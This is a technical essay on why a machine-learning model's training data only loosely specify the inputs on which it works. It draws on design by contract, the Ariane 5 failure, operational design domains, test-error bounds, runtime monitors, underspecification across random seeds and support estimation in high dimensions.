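# Training data as the unwritten input specification of a learned component

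## What says which inputs a program accepts, and what says it for a trained model?

An input specification states which inputs a program handles correctly. For an ordinary function, a programmer can often write it in one line. A trained model has no such line. Its behaviour comes from an algorithm that adjusts numerical parameters, often millions of them, until the model reproduces a collection of examples. The finished model accepts any input in the right format, but its answers may be reliable for only some of those inputs. The training examples are usually the best clue to which ones.

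The question comes up whenever engineers build a learned component into a larger system. A learned component consists of a trained model and the steps that prepare its input and process its output. A team that connects an aircraft's brakes to a camera-based sign detector has to decide at which airports and in what weather to trust the detector, since it will return an answer at any airport and in any weather.

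### Preconditions and contracts

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, set out a vocabulary for describing which inputs a program accepts, building on Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare's work on program proofs in the late 1960s. The vocabulary is based on commercial contracts. For example, a Paris courier promises delivery within four hours, provided the customer pays 100 francs and hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms with no side longer than 2 metres. If the parcel weighs 9 kilograms, the courier owes nothing. Similarly, a routine's precondition is what its inputs must satisfy for the guarantee about its output to hold, and its postcondition is that guarantee. Together, they make up the routine's contract.

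For a square-root routine, the lecture slide Aalborg University's *Obligations and Benefits in Sqrt* gives this contract, with r standing for the result:

- precondition: x ≥ 0
- postcondition: |r·r − x| ≤ 0.000001

The small tolerance allows for rounding. Anyone can tell, without running the routine or reading its code, that the promise does not cover −4. By Meyer's rule, a call with −4 is a bug in the calling code, while a wrong root of 9 is a bug in the routine. Under the principle Meyer calls No Hidden Clauses, a caller has to meet only the written conditions.

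An image classifier is a model that receives a picture and returns a label such as "bicycle". A common input format is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. If each is a whole number from 0 to 255, the count of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits. The classifier returns a label for every possible input, and an array of random numbers gets a label in the same form as a photograph of a bicycle.

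Meyer treats a missing precondition as equivalent to the clause "Require True", which any input satisfies. Taken literally, this means the classifier's contract covers noise, for which no correct label exists. The postcondition is also hard to check. A square root can be checked with one multiplication, but a person generally has to look at the picture to check a label.

A model's input format accepts more than the inputs the model is meant to handle. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to show that machine learning is safe enough for its use, distinguish the inputs a model can accept from those it may be expected to receive in its intended surroundings. Their example of the larger set is every 256 by 256 array of 8-bit grey values. Within that set they also distinguish inputs that arise when another part of the system fails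 and inputs that an attacker might construct. They count a fly on the camera lens as normal operation and a cracked lens as a failure. A component's valid range, meaning the inputs for which its developers intend a performance claim to hold, is part of the larger set, whether or not anyone has written it down.

### Ordinary software often leaves its range unwritten too

The square root example makes conventional programming look better specified than it usually is. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) notes that most software has no formal specification at all. The study examined 21 projects in three programming languages, chosen because their programmers used contracts. In most of them, more than a third of routines and classes had some contract, but many others could still have had none.

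The conditions still exist in programmers' heads. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) discusses a short function that computes the largest prime factor of n. Its programmer assumes that n is greater than 1 and not itself prime, and expects callers to ensure this. An automatic checker that was given a description of the correct output, but not these two assumptions, wrongly reported a bug at n = 1.

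Whether a bug report is right can also depend on conditions that the code doesn't state. An AI system warned the maintainers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, that one function could write past the end of a buffer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* that the function is safe if a helper routine returns a properly terminated string and reports its length correctly. Neither condition appears in the function. The real helper meets both, so the warning was wrong, but it could have been right with a different helper.

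The best-known case of an unwritten range is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. This account follows the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, with software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a whole number. BTW Media gives the formats as a 64-bit floating-point number and a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflow in such conversions and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

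That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the backup unit stopped, and the active unit stopped a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up. The conversion belonged to an alignment function that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

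The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the source code contained no justification for leaving some variables unprotected, and that the project partners had agreed to omit Ariane 5's trajectory from the unit's requirements. It argued that declaring such limitations should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

Unwritten ranges are an old problem, and they can be expensive. With a trained model, an engineer can recover less of the range afterwards. The Ariane limit was in the code, so an analyst could point to the conversion and name the largest safe value, and the engineers had got as far as listing the variable. Nobody can point to a corresponding line in a neural network. The assumption about surroundings does carry over to trained models. The Ariane software had worked on every trajectory it had been given, but those all came from a different rocket.

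### Training data as an encoding of requirements

A model's training data may reveal what its developers wanted even if its code does not. Ashmore and colleagues write that data describe the desired relationship between inputs and outputs, and equivalently that "these data encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". Anyone arguing that a model is safe therefore has to argue about its data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly treats training data and learning parameters as the source of most, if not all, of the low-level functional requirements on a learned component. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), which draws on interviews with data scientists, adds that training data need specified and validated requirements of their own, as code does. Some developers of systems based on language models now write the specification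 as data from the start. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes teams that encode requirements as reference datasets with scoring rules and thresholds, and run them throughout the system's life.

A dataset can fairly be said to encode requirements, but the requirements come first. Ashmore and colleagues treat requirements as an input to data collection and datasets as its output. They also ask that a dataset be relevant, and their example is a set of German road signs, which would not be relevant for a car meant for British roads. Even if the photographs are sharp and the labels perfect, the fault shows only when someone compares the data with a statement, made elsewhere, that the car is for Britain.

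The condition x ≥ 0 classifies every number as covered or not covered, whereas a dataset gives the desired output only for a finite list of inputs. A new photograph will almost never match any of those inputs exactly, so to draw conclusions about new inputs, developers need an assumption about where the data came from.

### Distribution, density, support and operating conditions

Training examples are usually assumed to be random draws. Lecture notes from Stanford University describe an unknown probability distribution over possible inputs, with each training example drawn independently from it, so that no draw affects the chances of another. For a spam filter, this might be a uniform distribution over all emails of up to 10,000 characters that somebody could conceivably receive. The distribution that developers assume their training examples came from is called the training distribution.

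Two further terms, density and support, describe the shape of a distribution. Suppose a model's only input is the temperature in a greenhouse, which ranges from 5 to 40 degrees but mostly stays near 22. The density is a function whose integral over any interval gives the probability of that interval, so it is high around 22 and low around 6. The support is the smallest closed set of inputs that carries all the probability, here the whole interval from 5 to 40. A reading of 45 degrees is outside the support. A reading of 6 is inside it, but a training set of a thousand readings may contain none near 6.

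Engineers who build vehicles and aircraft start with an operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions in which a component is designed to work. It is written as parameters, ranges and relations between them. An ODD for the greenhouse model might give a temperature range and a limit on humidity that tightens as the temperature rises. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses the term for the description of a model's input space in its requirements, and counts a careful account of how probable the inputs are as a key part of it. An ODD with such an account is close to a written training distribution, though people can write one without having any data.

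Engineers write operational design domains (ODDs) for real components, but the practice is new. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the ODD central to its planned rules for certifying AI. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define one. EASA (2026) was still collecting comments on the latest issue of its guidance in August 2026.

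### The promise behind a test score

A developer who reports, say, "95% accuracy" makes an implicit promise that can be stated in terms of two error rates. Let p be the distribution of inputs x with their correct outputs y. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model's true error rate R is its average loss over p, which is the share of wrong answers in an endless run of fresh draws. Nobody can compute R, because nobody knows p. The test error is the average loss over n examples that the developers set aside.

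According to lecture slides from ISTA (2018), the test error is an unbiased estimate of R if the test examples are independent draws from p and the developers chose the model independently of them. Training examples fail the second condition because they shaped the model. MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* also rules out examples used to tune the settings of the training procedure, since their independence is then no longer guaranteed.

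The promise is then this: on new inputs drawn independently from the distribution that produced the test examples, the average error will be close to the measured one. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, puts numbers on "close". For any tolerance ε, the probability that the test error misses R by more than ε is at most

2·exp(−2nε²)

For n = 10,000 test items and 99% confidence, this probability is set to 0.01, and solving for ε gives √(ln(200)/20,000), or about 0.0163. If the measured error is 5%, the interval for the true error is therefore about 3.4% to 6.6%. Intervals computed this way miss the true error for at most 1% of test sets. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

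Pai runs the calculation in reverse for the sign detector in an aircraft braking system. With a tolerance of 0.012 and a failure probability of 0.001, the detector needs at least 26,393 independent test images. Neighbouring frames of one video don't count as independent because they are nearly identical.

The formula does not depend on the size of the input, so ten thousand items give the same margin for a greenhouse thermometer as for a picture of 150,528 numbers. This holds for any p, however complicated. The guarantee needs so few items because it concerns only an average.

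Being drawn from p is also a strange precondition. A caller can test whether a number is non-negative, but cannot tell from a single photograph whether it was drawn from p, because that depends on the process that produced the photograph.

### What an average leaves out

If the inputs are divided into kinds, the true error is the sum of each kind's share of the draws times the error rate on that kind. If photographs taken through a wet lens make up 0.1% of draws and the model gets every one of them wrong, they add 0.001 × 1, or 0.1 percentage points, to the true error. The margin in the worked example was sixteen times that size.

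A test set of 10,000 items would hold about ten wet-lens photographs. If the model gets all ten wrong and its overall error is 5%, they will be among about 500 wrong answers, and nobody will notice them without sorting the errors by kind. A kind of input that makes up 0.01% of draws will be missing from about 37% of such test sets.

An accuracy of 95% is no comfort to a user whose lens is wet. As Pai points out, a model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, so resubmitting the same photograph will not help. The share of wet pictures can also change. If the component moves to a rainy port where a fifth of the pictures are wet, its error rate rises from 5% to about 24%, even though the model is the same. This does not violate Hoeffding's inequality, which applied to draws from the old distribution.

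Ashmore and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, that of small disjuncts, which are small, isolated regions of the input space that contain a single class. They list finding these regions as an open challenge. More random testing would find them slowly. To get the same margin of 1.6 points for wet-lens photographs alone, a developer would need 10,000 of them, which at one in a thousand means drawing about ten million photographs at random. Taking photographs through a deliberately wetted lens would be far quicker, but someone would first have to think of testing that condition.

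## Does the training data settle where the model works?

The range of a trained model can mean any of three sets of inputs: those within its operational design domain (ODD), those its training distribution would plausibly produce, or those on which that particular model is accurate enough, called its model scope. Each set can include inputs outside the others, so a developer cannot reliably determine the range from the training data.

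Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, worked out this division for aircraft that use a camera when landing. They took the idea of a model scope from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, who gave a formal definition. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, Ω(x) the correct answer, and X the set of all inputs for the task. The scope of f is then

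D_f = {x in X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Dario and colleagues loosen "correct" to "acceptably accurate". Because the definition refers to f, two models trained on the same data will usually have different scopes. It also refers to Ω, so nobody can tell whether an input is in scope without knowing the right answer, which is why Dario and colleagues call the definition purely theoretical. It would make a poor precondition, just as a square-root contract that read "use only where the routine returns the right root" would not help any caller.

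An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the operational design domain (ODD), because safety authorities recommend writing the ODD first and then collecting data to represent it. Dario and colleagues add that, in theory, the training distribution and the ODD need not be related.

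### A test on runway images

Their experiment shows how much the sets can differ in a real application. The component is a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, that draws a box around the runway in an image. The ODD includes limits on the aircraft's position and attitude during the approach. Of the 12,212 synthetic training images in a public dataset made for this task, only 7,868 (about 64%) were within those limits. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest, trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

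They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, some of them outside the ODD. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the images. Three monitors tried to reject these images:

- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the limits.
- The OOD monitor measured four properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with values that were extreme for the training set.
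- The model-scope monitor compared the detector's internal values with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The results, as percentages of all test images, were:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

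The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images. The detector was wrong on about 22% of those and about 20% of the images the monitor accepted. It therefore worked nearly as well outside the ODD as inside, although Dario and colleagues had trained it only on images from inside. The OOD monitor was about as weak at separating the images the detector got right from those it got wrong. The model-scope monitor did better, as the detector was wrong on about 38% of the images that monitor rejected.

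Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combination catches nearly as many errors as the three catch separately. That reading is generous, because the combination rejected about 41% of the images and caught 9.7 points of the 20.2% error rate, while rejecting as many images at random would have caught about 8.2 points. Among the images that all three accepted, the error rate was still about 18%. They also say that the monitors reject too many good answers for safety-critical use.

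The OOD monitor was more useful on images that Dario and colleagues had corrupted. Under the heaviest random noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected all of them. Under the lightest noise, the monitor also rejected nearly every image, although the detector was still right on 68%. In this test, only a large departure from the training data was a good sign that the detector would be wrong.

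### Errors on familiar inputs, correct answers on unfamiliar ones

Photographs of everyday objects show the same mismatch. Guérin and colleagues used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. It misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, even though training examples are as clearly in-distribution as any input can be. It classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and its errors included labelling an unaltered picture of a frog as a ship.

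They also brightened the test images. At brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. These results show no obvious point at which the images become out of distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues argue from such cases that OOD detection is a poor substitute for detecting errors. To test this, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine kinds of unfamiliar images and tried two network designs, giving 54 cases. The unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained deliberate attacks. Even for new classes, where the model cannot be right, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases.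 It missed more with the other kinds. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether they were scored on detecting OOD images or errors.

The 7% depends on the mix of images. If a model is wrong on 6% of 10,000 familiar images and on all 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or about 6%. With only 1,000 images of new classes, it misses 600 of 1,600, or 37.5%. When unfamiliar inputs are rare in deployment, most errors may be on familiar ones, which would strengthen the argument.

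Their remedy is to judge monitors by the errors they catch. Developers can do that in a laboratory with labelled images, but a monitor in service still has no access to Ω. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) avoids this problem by proposing that an input is in scope if the model's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its final stage has been shown to rely on. A monitor could check this without knowing the correct answer. However, this definition covers a different set of inputs, since the features could be present and the final estimate still wrong.

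### Intended conditions that the data never covered

An input can also be clearly within the intended use but absent from the training data. A weather service most wants warnings of the strongest tropical cyclones, but these are so rare that a training record may contain none of a given strength.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately left strong storms out of the training data for FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The full data covered global weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample with tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every Category 3 to 5 cyclone and was a quarter of the samples. For a control version, they removed a quarter at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category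 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well but underestimated their strength. In the version trained without strong storms, the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while a Category 5 storm is below 970. This version also predicted that storms that were already strong at the start of a forecast would weaken. Its accuracy on global weather matched the other versions, so an overall score would not have revealed the problem. The model did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin. It showed some skill in that basin, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

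The 2025 experiment is little guide to how good AI cyclone forecasts are today. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces a model trained partly on a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were ahead of those from leading operational models by a day or more. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 cyclones, found that two operational AI models outperformed a physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The experiment shows what happens when a model's training data lack a kind of event and nothing similar makes up for it.

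Forecasts of the April 2024 storm in Dubai had the opposite outcome. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report a peak of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km across. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm, while FuXi, trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, forecast less than 33 mm.

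Sun and colleagues suggest that GraphCast and AIFS learned from storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, which they call translocation, rather than extrapolating from weaker rain in Dubai. The training data contained many such storms with as much rain or more. Their evidence comes from further training on altered data and from measuring which parts of the map influence a forecast. Retraining the models from scratch without the distant storms would be a more direct test, but it was too expensive. If they are right, the forecast counts as an OOD success when the storm is compared with the training data for Dubai, but not when it is compared with the training data for the whole hemisphere.

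### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

FuXi's miss suggests that training data alone do not settle where a model works, but FuXi differs from the other two models in many ways. A cleaner comparison changes only the random seed, the number that determines things like a network's starting parameters and the order in which it receives examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran that comparison on several kinds of model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

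Their simplest example is an epidemic. Infections grow at first at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so both fit the early data equally well. In the standard model, however, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%.

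D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. On the usual test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary test score only weakly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted images, so picking the copy with the best test score would not have helped.

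Pairs of copies also disagreed on the labels of 16% of the ordinary test images. At least one copy in the pair must be wrong about each of those images, so even within the training distribution, the data did not determine which images the model would label correctly. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, pairs disagreed on 51% of the images.

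The problem also arises when a model is used as intended. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, which they would have to do with whatever camera a clinic owns. The models differed more in performance on images from a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test set.

Later work has found the same effect in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model to 460 hours of read English six times, starting from the same parameters but using a different random seed each time. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the held-out recordings did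 worst on Common Voice.

More data helps only in some cases. Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied how unevenly the models performed across different groups of speakers. The effect of the seed on these gaps grew when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech. It shrank, but did not disappear, with 960 hours of more varied speech.

Scale can also help models agree. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. Late in training, the larger ones became more alike across seeds, while the smallest did not. Agreement was strongest on frequent words, and on rare words the models ended up further apart than before training. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result does not show how much today's largest models still disagree.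 It does suggest that models agree first where data are plentiful.

### Failures close to the training examples

Adversarial perturbations are the main objection to trusting a model even very near its training examples. These are changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice and are chosen to make the model fail.

Suppose a developer declares that an image classifier covers every picture within a distance r of some training picture, where distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the pictures' values. If an attacker changes each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 training picture by one step, the picture moves by √150,528, or about 388. Brightening it evenly by ten steps moves it by about 3,880, although it still looks much the same. A radius large enough to cover the brightened picture also covers every one-step change, including any that fool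 the model. A radius below 388 would exclude nearly all new photographs.

A better measure of distance would not fully solve this, because which direction of shift is harmful depends on the model. D'Amour and colleagues analysed simple networks with a first layer of fixed random weights. Two such networks with separately drawn weights had practically the same error on ordinary inputs, but the researchers could find a small shift that, added to every input, tripled the error of one and hardly affected the other. No region defined from the data alone can suit both networks, since the shifted inputs are largely outside the first network's scope but within the second's.

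Researchers disagree about whether inputs altered by an attacker are out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues list them as a kind of out-of-distribution input, while Dario and colleagues count them as in-distribution errors. Both views are defensible, because a perturbed photograph is close to the training data but came from an attacker, not from the process that produced the data.

For some models, one can prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the answer to a given input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that this provable robustness also varies widely with the seed. Seeds that did well by this measure on one test set also did well on another for handwritten digits, but the link was weak for images of frost on Mars.

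### What architecture and training contribute

Someone who regards training data as the specification could reply that developers also choose the architecture and training procedure, which help determine where the model works. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One rule counts a string as valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other if its brackets are properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule, and the training data contained no strings of that kind.

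Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. On strings where the rules disagree, some models counted, some checked nesting, and a few relied on the first bracket alone. Single-layer models never learned nesting, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the random seed and on settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

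The quantity that training minimises also matters. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35. A model trained on squared error will therefore understate extremes even if its data contain plenty of them. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reported that AI models underestimated records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that such comparisons mostly used models trained on squared error. They tested two AI models that each produce an ensemble of possible forecasts instead of a single one. Of the heat records in 2022, 39% to 45% were above every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For the AI ensembles, the figure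 was 9% to 21%.

Other evidence suggests that data matter most. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. The training data determined the trend, while model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect. This is compatible with the bracket experiment, because a loss averaged over a whole dataset can follow the training data closely while models still differ on particular kinds of input.

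Training data can therefore be called a specification only in a weak sense. Ordinary specifications also allow many programs. Two square-root routines may handle −4 differently, but callers know from the condition x ≥ 0 not to rely on either result. A dataset includes no such condition to mark the inputs on which models trained on it may differ.

Adding the architecture and training procedure to the specification leaves fewer possible models, and adding the seed and every detail of the hardware and software would leave just one. But that full specification would describe an implementation rather than a requirement, so labelling the frog as a ship would count as correct. Developers still need a separate statement of what the model is for and must test each trained model against it, including any retrained on the same data with a new seed.

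## Can the region covered by high-dimensional data be recovered from samples?

Even if training data do not settle where a model works, it would help to know which inputs the data cover. Statisticians call this support estimation, which means using n independent draws from an unknown distribution to recover its support, the region where draws can fall. This is feasible when each input consists of a few measured quantities. For inputs with thousands of values, such as pictures, no method can do it from a realistic number of samples unless the data have some simple structure. Tests for such structure have given mixed results.

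### Boxes, hulls and balls

The simplest estimate is a box bounded by the smallest and largest training values of each input. A new draw falls outside the range of any one input with probability at most 2/(n + 1), because its value is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, and only the lowest and highest ranks are outside. For the CIFAR-10 training pictures, n = 50,000 and each picture has D = 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Adding the bound over all 3,072 values gives a chance of at most about 12% that a new picture falls outside the box.

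The box can include many inputs that don't resemble the data. In a large photograph collection, nearly every pixel is close to black in one picture and close to white in another, so the box contains almost every possible array, including noise. A box also fits rounded shapes less tightly as the number of dimensions grows. A ball fills 52% of the smallest box around it in three dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and less than one part in 10⁶⁹ in a hundred.

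The convex hull is a tighter region, made up of all weighted averages of the training examples, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that above roughly 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the hull.

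Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that if points are drawn uniformly at random from a D-dimensional ball, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of n earlier ones tends to 0 as D grows, provided n is below 2^(D/2)/D. At D = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

Balestriero and colleagues also state that the probability tends to 1 above the threshold, which is far too optimistic. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of new points are so far from the centre that a slice through any one of them, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off less than 10⁻⁹³ of the ball's volume. The new point can be in the hull only if an earlier point is in the piece cut off, so enclosing such points would take something like 10⁹³ samples.

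Pictures are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real ones. They cut patches of increasing size from the centre of pictures in CIFAR, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The share of test patches inside the hull of the training patches fell exponentially with the number of values in the patch, and was negligible long before the patches reached full size. The features a trained network computes from a picture gave similar results. With 10 randomly chosen features out of 512, 92% of CIFAR test images were inside the hull, but only 21% were with 20 features and none with 30.

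Even data with a simple underlying structure can require too many samples for the hull to be useful. In one synthetic test, the data lay on a curve that wound through many dimensions. One number was enough to identify each point, but the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the curve.

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) found that, for whole images, every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of its dataset's training images. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while pairs of training images were 4,838 units apart on average.

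The hull is therefore useless as a stated envelope. Every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside it, although ordinary classifiers label more than nine in ten of them correctly. The hull also contains the average of a frog photograph and a ship photograph, which resembles nothing in the collection.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that good models work almost entirely outside the convex hull of their training data, so an input's being outside it is little indication of whether the model's answer is right. Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate steps outside the hull, which every test image requires, from inputs beyond the scope of the data, such as liver scans given to a classifier of shoes. He does not claim to know exactly where the boundary between the two lies.

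In 1980, Devroye and Wise proposed a more flexible estimate, the union of balls of radius r centered on the samples. This can follow any shape, including one with holes or separate pieces, but it needs a suitable radius. To cover a region with the volume of a ball of radius 1, the small balls must have at least that much total volume, so n·r^D must be at least 1. With the n and D of CIFAR-10, r must be at least 0.996, which makes each small ball nearly as wide as the ball of radius 1.

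Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2020), in *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*, study an alternative that describes the region with a single polynomial inequality, which is much more compact than a list of balls. However, the method uses every product of up to k input values, and the number of products should stay below n. For k = 2, a CIFAR-10 picture has 4.7 million such products. Vu and colleagues demonstrate the method in two and six dimensions.

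### The best error any method can guarantee

Perhaps a cleverer estimator would do better. To find out how much better, statisticians need a measure of error, and the usual choice is the Hausdorff distance. For a true region S and an estimate T, it is

d_H(S, T) = max{ max over x in S of d(x, T), max over y in T of d(y, S) }

where d(x, T) is the distance from x to the nearest point of T. If greenhouse temperatures really range from 5 to 40 degrees and the estimate is 6 to 42, the Hausdorff distance is 2 degrees. The largest mistake anywhere sets the score, so a single missed corner can spoil an otherwise good estimate.

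Aamari, Aaron and Levrard (2021), in *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary*, collect the known error rates and prove new ones. The rates are minimax, which means they give the expected error of the best possible method on the least favourable distribution in a given class. If the region has as many dimensions as the inputs have values, the error is of order

(log n/n)^(1/D)

Here n is the number of samples, D is the number of values per input, and log is the natural logarithm. "Of order" leaves out a constant factor that does not depend on n.

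A rough argument explains the formula. Dividing the region into cells of side r gives about (1/r)^D cells. A cell with no sample might or might not belong to the region, so nearly every cell needs one. Random draws hit many cells repeatedly before they reach the last one, which multiplies the number of samples needed by about log n. Setting n equal to (1/r)^D · log n and solving for r gives the rate.

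If we ignore the constant and take the size of the region as 1, the error with three inputs and 50,000 samples is about 0.06. With 3,072 inputs and the same number of samples, the error is 0.997, so the samples provide almost no information about where the region ends. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take more than 10³⁰⁷² samples.

No method improves on this rate without further assumptions, and returning the training set achieves it, so a developer cannot improve the rate just by replacing the data with a neater description of the same region. Assuming the region is convex does not help, because a convex region can have sharp corners. Assuming it also has a smooth boundary improves the exponent to 2/(D + 1), which lowers the error from 0.997 to 0.995. Aamari and colleagues call this setting "a hopeless scenario" for high-dimensional data.

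### If the data lie on a smooth surface

The solution is to assume that data occupy far fewer dimensions than their format allows. Suppose a camera films an object on a turntable. Each picture has thousands of values, but one number, the angle, determines all of them, so the pictures form a curve in the space of possible pictures. Under the manifold hypothesis, real high-dimensional data likewise lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, whose low dimension d is called the intrinsic dimension of the data.

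For a smooth d-dimensional surface with a boundary, Aamari and colleagues prove that the best possible error is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

(log n/n)^(2/(d + 1))

If the surface has no boundary, the exponent is 2/d. Neither exponent depends on D, the number of recorded values. The turntable angle has no boundary because it wraps around, but brightness has a lowest and a highest value. Most valid ranges have such limits, so the rate with a boundary usually applies.

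The 2 in the exponent comes from smoothness. A smooth surface is nearly flat at small scales, so a flat patch of radius ε misses it by only about ε². The extra 1 comes from having to find the edge. Locating the edge to within ε² requires a sample in a strip that is ε wide in d − 1 directions and ε² deep, and so has volume ε^(d + 1).

The theorem requires that the surface not bend too sharply or fold back too close to itself. Aamari and colleagues express this through the surface's reach, the largest distance within which every point has a single closest point on the surface. The density must also stay above some minimum everywhere on the surface. If that minimum falls by a factor of a thousand, as it might when the data include a rare condition such as a wet lens, their lower bound implies that achieving the same error takes a thousand times as many samples.

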